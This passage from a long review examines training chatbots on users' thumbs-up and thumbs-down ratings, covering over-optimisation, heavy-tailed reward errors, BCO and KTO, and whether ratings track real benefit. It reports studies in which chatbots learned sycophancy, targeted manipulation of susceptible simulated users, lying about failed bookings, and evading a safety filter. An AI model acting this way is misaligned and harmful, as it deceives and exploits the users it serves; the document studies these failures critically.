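Staying closer to the reference policy is safer if that policy is already good, but it can also preserve a fault. Suppose the reference policy gives B twice as often as A, and β is 1. With clean labels, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, it gives A only 43% of the time, so it still gives B more often, even though most users prefer A and the reward model ranks the two correctly.

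A developer could lower β to make up for the flips, but this would also magnify the reward model's chance errors. With 100 clean labels, the estimated gap would be 1.10, with a standard error of about 0.23. With 30% flips, it would be 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.20. The flips shrink the gap by nearly two thirds but hardly change the standard error, so a β low enough to restore the preference would make the effect of chance errors much larger than it was with clean labels.

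A consistent bias doesn't shrink in this way. If 75% of users prefer a flattering reply to a frank one, the gap is again 1.10, and at a β of 0.25 the policy flatters 99% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that such amplification occurs even in an idealised case with unlimited data and exact optimisation under a KL penalty. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of drift depends on the covariance, under the original policy, between a reply's endorsement of the user's view and its reward. When β is large, the formula for π* gives

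change in the share of endorsing replies ≈ covariance / β.

If endorsing replies make up a share q of the reference policy's output, the covariance between endorsement and score is q(1 − q) times the difference between their average score and that of other replies. Whenever endorsing replies score higher on average, the policy drifts towards endorsement, and a larger penalty weight β reduces this drift but doesn't eliminate it.

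### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI (a different Gao from the one who tested deliberately wrong labels). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its choices, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the small and large models.

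Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true quality followed one of two curves:

- picking the best of n replies: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constant a reflects the initial benefit of moving away from the starting policy, and b how quickly that benefit fades. With best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers derived the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

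Training the reward model on more data raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then tested penalties of several strengths. At a given distance from the starting policy, true quality was about the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the start, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the smaller reward model's score at a given distance, so the score overstated true quality by more. The researchers caution that these results may depend heavily on their training settings.

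They also explain why random error alone shouldn't produce a peak. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Among replies selected for high scores, the expected gain in quality is

gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

If the noise has half the variance of the quality, two thirds of the gain in score is a real improvement in quality. Random error wastes some of the optimisation, but quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they measured mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but the policy could write answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

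The researchers acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they need. If users' approval were the measure of true quality and users liked flattery, a policy could become steadily more flattering without its measured quality ever falling.

Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for how far a policy should move. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, a policy within K nats of the reference policy, using M comparisons, can improve quality by at most

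s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, which reflects how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more nats of movement. Randomly flipping 30% of labels is like dividing the number of comparisons by 6.25, which would reduce the justified movement by about 1.8 nats. The policy should stay closer to the reference policy when ratings are noisier, and with β fixed, the shrunken scores already keep it closer.

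The slow growth with more data also appeared when the researchers approximated π* by reweighting sampled replies to each prompt. But they did not train a policy or use human raters, so the rule for setting K is still mostly theoretical.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

These theories assume that extreme scores are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what could happen if they are not. In the paper, the reward is the sum of true usefulness and an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if, as x grows, the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

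Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a reply from the reference policy scoring above x falls as 1/x³, and that the highest scores go to meaningless text. About one reply in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such replies 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, and its KL divergence from the reference policy can be as low as 0.15 nats. If the policy instead produces replies that score above a million, one in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the KL divergence can be about 0.0003 nats. The other replies hardly change, so a company would see an excellent average score and a tiny KL divergence even though the policy was no more useful than before.

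If scores followed a bell curve, moving 0.15 nats from the reference policy could raise the average score by at most 0.55 standard deviations. A heavy tail removes this limit and makes the sum Z in the formula for π* infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no optimum.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if usefulness and error are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. This does not match the peaks that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors depend on quality. Training that favors a reward model's errors may also favor features that make replies worse.

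They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. The best string scored about 2 points above average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference policy, for a gain of about 0.02 points. These results make the catastrophic case unlikely for those models, though a stronger search might find worse strings. Nobody has published such a test of a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

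A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. With thumbs feedback, a developer can use the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, which lies between 0 and 1, as the reward instead of the unbounded score behind it. The odds of one reply over another can then grow by a factor of at most exp(1/β), where β is the penalty's weight. That limit is 2.7 when β is 1 but about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used a bounded reward at ByteDance, the predicted probability that the policy's reply would beat an existing good answer to the same prompt. Once a reply was very likely to win, making it more extreme barely raised the reward. They report that the policy could move fairly far from its starting point without reward hacking. Even with this bound, a flattering phrase that raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 75% still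 increases the reward substantially.

### Training on thumbs without a separate reward model

The formula for π* also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Any policy can therefore serve as its own reward model, implicitly giving high scores to the replies it makes more likely than the reference policy does. The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two replies to the same prompt. It doesn't cancel when a user rates a single reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so methods for binary feedback need a reference point to replace it.

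Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, introduced a method known as BCO. Write r_θ for β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the reward implied by the policy during training. The loss is

loss = −E_up[log σ(r_θ − δ)] − E_down[w(x) · log σ(δ − r_θ)],

where the averages are over replies with a thumbs-up and replies with a thumbs-down. The reference point δ is halfway between the average implied rewards of the two groups. Training raises the implied reward of liked replies above δ and lowers that of disliked replies below it.

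Jung and colleagues justify this by proving that for any two rewards r₁ and r₂,

−log σ(r₁ − r₂) < −log σ(r₁) − log σ(−r₂).

The left side is DPO's loss for a pair, and the right side is the loss for labelling the two replies separately. Making the right side small therefore makes the left side small too. Subtracting δ from both rewards leaves the left side unchanged and brings the right side closer to it.

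This argument assumes that likes and dislikes come from the same mix of prompts, but if a chatbot writes well and codes badly, most likes will be on writing and most dislikes on code. The weight w(x) corrects for this by dividing the estimated chance that the prompt came from the liked group by the chance that it came from the disliked group. Dislikes on writing prompts then count for more and those on coding prompts for less, which counters the tendency to learn the kind of request instead of the quality of the reply. The weight depends only on the prompt, so it can't correct for users who reward flattery or goodbyes regardless of the prompt.

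Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took a different approach, based on a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let ρ be log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The losses for single replies are

thumbs-up: λ_up · [1 − σ(β(ρ − z))]

thumbs-down: λ_down · [1 − σ(β(z − ρ))].

In theory, z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Calculating it would require sampling many new replies, so KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with a reply to a different prompt, averages ρ over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If the policy raises the probability of liked replies only by favouring similar text whatever the prompt, z rises too and the loss hardly improves, so the policy has to learn what made those replies suitable for their prompts.

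KTO and BCO treat surprising labels differently. Suppose a reply has a thumbs-up, but the policy has already learned to avoid it, so its implied reward is 4 points below the reference point. Compared with a label on a reply at the reference point, this label has about 7% of the influence under KTO and nearly twice the influence under BCO. KTO's low weighting limits the damage when such a label is a mistake, but it also discounts correct labels that are hard for the policy to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may underfit complicated preferences as a result. They recommend KTO for binary feedback, especially when likes and dislikes are unbalanced, and DPO for pairwise choices with little noise.

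KTO performed as well as DPO or better on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. To test unbalanced feedback, the researchers randomly removed up to 90% of the liked replies and gave the rest more weight. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on this data still beat one trained with DPO on all the pairs. In another test, they kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. Another 7-billion-parameter model, trained with KTO on what remained, won 63% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers. Training with DPO on all the pairs gave 60%, a difference within the margin of error.

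Jung and colleagues found KTO less reliable. They simulated thumbs by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a like and anything lower as a dislike. On two of three such datasets, KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model, though it worked with a larger one. In another test, most likes came from one kind of task and most dislikes from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both a liked and a disliked reply, KTO and an unweighted version of BCO made the model worse at the task that supplied most of the dislikes, while the full version of BCO still improved it.

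These findings are compatible. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed likes at random, so the remaining likes covered the same kinds of prompt as the dislikes. In Jung and colleagues' tests, likes and dislikes covered different prompts, as they probably would in a real product. KTO seems to work well with few likes, but less well when likes and dislikes come from different kinds of prompt.

BCO's reference point, δ, can also cause trouble when one kind of thumb is much rarer. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, point out that averaging the rewards of a batch pulls δ towards the more common label. If one liked reply has an implied reward of 2 and nine disliked ones have −1, the batch average is −0.7, while the midpoint between the groups is 0.5. Ma and colleagues keep a separate running average for each group to hold δ at the midpoint.

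None of these tests used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a product's users. KTO had mixed results when Liu and colleagues applied it to praise and complaints from real conversations.

Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also describes how win rates change with distance from the reference policy in models trained with DPO and similar methods. Correcting the objective for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Policies with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, so a strict penalty can produce a policy that has mostly learned the crudest features the ratings reward.

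### Other ways to limit over-optimisation

Early stopping requires a measure of quality other than the reward being optimised. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write stories and used a much stronger model as the expert judge. In one set of experiments, they collected about 100 expert grades every 50 training steps and stopped when the average fell clearly. Over-optimisation usually appeared within a few hundred steps, at a point that varied between runs, and was hard to reverse. Stopping early limits the damage from replies that the reward model misjudges, but it does not correct random label errors. It can catch a bias only if the judge doesn't share it. More thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the same users would not reveal flattery they enjoy, and the reward models used to check version 12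 of *CharacterFlywheel* missed its faults on user traffic.

Some developers replace the reference policy with a more recent version as training proceeds. The penalty then slows the change in each round but no longer limits the total change. If training reaches the optimum in every round and the scores stay the same, k rounds are equivalent to dividing β by k. With β at 1, the flattering reply from the earlier example would rise from 1% to 7%, 36%, 80% and 97% over four rounds. The slower change helps if the company uses the extra time to collect ratings on the new outputs. Staying close to the most recent policy may also reduce over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues used a learning algorithm that discourages large steps away from that policy, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why.

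A small weight on approval can offset a bias that another reward opposes. In the earlier example, flattery raised the total reward only when approval's share exceeded one third. If the weight is slightly too high, the KL penalty determines how much flattery increases. At a weight of 0.35, the net gain from flattery is only 0.05 points. With β at 0.25, flattery that started at 1% rises to 1.2%, but with β at 0.01 it rises to 60%. The penalty is therefore good at containing small mistakes in the weights. If no other reward discourages a habit, a lower weight only slows its spread. It also shrinks the useful part of the approval signal by the same factor, so it doesn't make noisy ratings more informative.

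Updating the reward model with ratings of new outputs addresses its errors on unfamiliar replies. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final quality. The gain comes entirely from slowing the decline, and the share of optimisation wasted on random error stays the same. Collecting more labels at each stage would reduce that share.

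Ye and Benton tested the approach. Training the story writer against a weak judge that was never updated achieved 8% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's grades. Repeatedly fine-tuning the judge on the expert's assessments of new stories achieved about 80% with up to 20 times fewer expert grades than direct training, and matched direct training with three times fewer. Judges trained only on the expert's numerical scores, without the written explanations, were much easier to over-optimise. A thumb contains even less information than a numerical score, so a company relying on thumbs would probably need many more of them, or more frequent updates.

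New ratings would soon show that users dislike a chatbot that says goodbye for no reason, but they would not correct flattery if users kept rewarding it. To reduce flattery, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with the user. In the earlier example, subtracting 2 points would keep the flattering reply at 1% for any value of β. The paper describes this as fairly simple if a developer has a reliable detector of agreement, and cites experiments in which such penalties reduced sycophancy. It is less clear how much of the benefit of preference training would remain. Users are often right, and a policy that loses points for every agreement would learn to contradict them even then.

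## Whether users' ratings track what serves them

Even if every rating showed exactly what the user thought of the reply, with no slips, jokes or malice, training on ratings would still serve users poorly when the reply they like best isn't the one that helps them most. This can happen because users rate a reply before they know whether it helped, because people like to hear that they are right, and because users who leave ratings may want different things from those who don't.

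### Ratings that come before the outcome

Users usually rate a reply soon after reading it, before they know how well it will work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared users' opinions of a writing assistant with its effect on their work. The Microsoft Research team had 297 American workers write two business briefs with an AI assistant, one on a four-day week for city employees and the other on hybrid working. For the first brief, about half of them used a version that made them plan before it wrote anything. One panel had them specify the brief's readers and purpose, and another divided the task into parts. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

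A language model calibrated on human ratings scored the briefs from 1 to 4, and those written with the panels scored 0.09 points (0.29 standard deviations) higher. Human raters who read 107 of the briefs found a larger advantage. But the people who had used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control of it.

Their rating may have been reasonable. Planning raised the average writing time from 16 minutes to 28, and a busy person might decide that a slightly better brief wasn't worth the extra time. However, they gave the rating before some of the benefits appeared. On the second brief, people who had used the panels earlier still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the others, although both groups took about 11 minutes. Three days later, 65% of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though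 only about half the participants answered that survey. An assistant trained on immediate helpfulness ratings would probably learn to drop the planning questions.

Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare the brief they wrote with the one they would otherwise have written. Most people who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also have nothing to compare the response with. People can also make the opposite error and overrate AI's help. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

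*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared likes with outcomes more directly, in a study of AI prompts for people writing about gratitude. Among the 110 participants who rated at least one prompt, those who liked a larger share of the prompts reported a better experience (rank correlation 0.33), but the share they liked was not significantly associated with changes in their well-being. The sample was too small to rule out a weak link, and participants liked about 87% of the prompts, so the ratings varied too little to explain much.

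### How people rate agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that people favour responses that agree with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) recounts that human preference data can favour such responses even when they are no more truthful than others.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how a chatbot's agreement affects users. They had 800 participants recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each participant a version instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

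| What participants reported | Difference with the agreeing chatbot | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 | −10% |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |

These results don't show that the agreeing chatbot gave worse advice. Some participants may have been in the right, and the chatbot they liked less had instructions to condemn them. Participants might have rated a chatbot that weighed both sides as highly as the one that agreed with them.

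The team's other two experiments avoid part of this problem. The 1,605 participants imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and each read a single reply. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that an agreeing reply lowered willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Neither a warm style nor telling participants that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to this effect. All the team's experiments measured intentions, not whether participants went on to apologise.

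Naveed and Fain compared less extreme alternatives, using four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be agreeable to different degrees. Each of 200 participants discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions.

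| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | n/a | n/a |
| No special instructions | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Putting accuracy first lowered the ratings, but making the standard model more agreeable didn't raise them. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests users don't reward ever more agreement. However, participants rated the strongly agreeable version about as highly as the standard one, even though it abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. If some other part of training made a model that agreeable, users' ratings might do little to correct it.

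The study can't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. If they disliked how it was expressed, a more tactful model could regain their approval without losing accuracy. And because the researchers measured accuracy and ratings in different tasks, they didn't show that anyone preferred a false answer. In a second experiment, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on their emails. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly, so frankness brought no measurable benefit on this easy task.

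### Approval of conversations that may weaken autonomy

Experiments like these collect a rating from every participant, whereas thumbs in a product come only from the few users who choose to leave them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They used AI classifiers to find conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to form false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement with Claude's, or hand over personal decisions to Claude. In one typical case, a person repeatedly asked Claude what to text a romantic interest and seemed to send its drafts word for word.

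From a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in only 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, depending on the subject. But among the rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so the cause probably isn't just that people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

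In a small number of conversations, the researchers found signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had acted against their own values by following Claude's advice or using its drafts did so much less often than average. Some of them had sent a message Claude wrote and later said "it wasn't me." This fits the idea that people rate differently once they know the outcome, but the comparison is partly circular, because the classifiers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

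The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues add that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and may over-represent problems, and that the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed over the year. A small group can also supply a disproportionate share of the ratings. If 2% of users mainly want validation and rate ten times as often as everyone else, they supply 17% of the ratings.

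A company that knew how likely each group was to leave feedback could weight the ratings to correct the average. That would help if the chatbot behaved the same way with everyone, but a chatbot can adapt its replies to each user.

### Training on users who reward manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when some users approve of replies that harm them. Language models played the users because running the experiment on real people would have raised ethical problems. The chatbot was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had safety training and, with a few exceptions, behaved well at first.

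| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wanted encouragement to drink, gamble, steal or give in to a similar urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Asked for a ticket, room or table, and couldn't see that the booking system had failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Was unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
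| Politics | Asked a question that revealed a political leaning | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The simulated users scored replies from 1 to 10. Language models were bad at leaving thumbs only occasionally, as real users do, so the researchers labelled the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the scores stopped rising. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

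At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing its users into two groups. Gullible or dependent users still rewarded harmful encouragement, while independent users rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could read notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, it learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give everyone else sound advice.

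The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty helps to explain why so few susceptible users were enough, because it applies to each prompt separately. If the prompt contains notes about the user, the tastes of the other 98% don't affect which reply scores best with that user. The size of the susceptible group only affects how quickly training finds that reply. The labelling method probably sped up the search. If the susceptible 2% gave the highest scores, they could supply nearly a third of the thumbs-up examples, which were the top-scoring sixteenth (6.25%).

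Removing the notes about gullibility did not prevent targeting. In one variation, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target susceptible users faster than before, perhaps because describing a user as gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another variation, half the users were susceptible, and all users opened with the same messages, so the chatbot had to infer who was susceptible from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

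Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. First they mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working. The tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour without the safeguard, since the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as the original model.

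The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the filter's four versions worked best in every setting, and in the booking setting it backfired. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions stated that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

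The experiment shows what can happen when a chatbot is trained on approval that rewards manipulation, but not how many real users give such approval, because the researchers built that behaviour into the simulation. They acknowledge that other details were unrealistic too. The booking system always failed, and simulated users who took a harmful step enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more generously.

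Real ratings are also much scarcer. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, if 2% of users were susceptible and rated as often as everyone else, they would leave about 20 hearts per million replies. So few hearts might never overcome a model's safety training, though a service that sends a billion replies would collect 20,000 of them. The side effects Meta found when it trained on real hearts were much milder than anything in the simulation, but its checks could easily have missed bad advice aimed at a few people.

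### What thumbs get right, and where annotators fail too

Most chatbot requests have little to do with addiction or quarrels, and for ordinary requests a thumbs-down often marks a real failure. Crowdworkers agreed with most of the dislikes that users gave BlenderBot 3. The Claude users who regretted acting on its advice also gave fewer thumbs-up, as we would expect if ratings track what serves users.

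But a rating can correctly signal a failure and still train the model to behave worse. In the booking simulation, users gave the chatbot a thumbs-down when it admitted an error. The error was real, but the honest reply hadn't caused it, and training on the dislikes taught the chatbot to hide the problem. An engineer who read those conversations would have repaired the booking system instead.

Paid annotators can be misled too. Williams and colleagues cite work from the same year in which models trained on annotators' feedback learned to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. They think many of their own findings may also apply to annotators, with one important difference. A model may have a lot of information about its user, but it usually has none about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

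Sharma and colleagues tested whether a conventional preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would do better than users' ratings. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The preference model therefore offered no real protection against such replies, but it didn't strongly favour them either, whereas users' ratings might have been expected to.

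### Whether return visits are evidence of benefit

Defenders of approval often cite return visits, as Han and colleagues did when they chose hearts. Returning seems a more serious endorsement than tapping a heart because it takes more effort, but it shows only that the user expects another visit to be worthwhile. That expectation depends on what the user knows about the results of earlier visits. A programmer soon finds out if a chatbot's code crashes and can switch to another tool, but a person whom a chatbot has talked out of apologising to a friend may never learn that an apology would have worked.

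In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people were more inclined to reuse the chatbot that left them less willing to make amends. The participants only said they intended to return, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update did bring users back more often.

Frequent use can be a symptom of harm. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude before nearly everything they did, asked it whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed about message limits. A retention measure would count these users as successes, and would count someone who stopped using Claude because it had solved their problem as a loss.

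Return visits are therefore fairly good evidence that a coding tool serves its users, but weak evidence that a companion or adviser does. This is a problem for Meta, because its training increased heart reactions mostly in role-play and companionship.

### Rating after the consequences

If people rate too early, a company could ask them later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which avoids the wait. Evaluators rate the AI's advice after seeing a simulated account of what happened when the user followed it. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this gave users significantly more real benefit than training on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. This suggests that a model can serve people better without annoying them.

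The method depends on the simulated future being roughly accurate. If the simulation wrongly shows flattering advice ending well, the evaluator will reward flattery. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages, and the aftermath of a family quarrel would surely be harder to simulate than that of a purchase.

Waiting for the real outcome avoids this problem, but late ratings have to compete with early ones. As an invented example, suppose a booking has failed. Users who rate at once give a thumbs-up to 90% of false confirmations and 30% of honest admissions. Users who rate after the date of the trip give a thumbs-up to 5% of the false confirmations and 60% of the honest admissions. If h is the share of ratings that come late, the average rewards are

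false confirmation: 0.9(1 − h) + 0.05h

honest admission: 0.3(1 − h) + 0.6h.

Honesty earns more only if h is above 52%. If 5% of ratings come late, the company has to give each of them more than 20 times the weight of an immediate one to get h that high. Late ratings are also hard to collect. About half of Microsoft's participants didn't answer a survey after three days, even though answering gave them a chance of a £30 reward.

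Some products can observe outcomes without asking users. Cursor and Tencent, for example, track what happens to suggested code. A company could also use late ratings as a test instead of a reward. It could ask a random sample of users a week later whether the advice had worked, and hold back any release that did worse. This would need far fewer answers than training does.

None of this helps if the user never discovers the harm. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had endorsed. Many appeared to act on these beliefs, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most still held them at the end of the conversation, so they might well have given another thumbs-up if asked again a month later.
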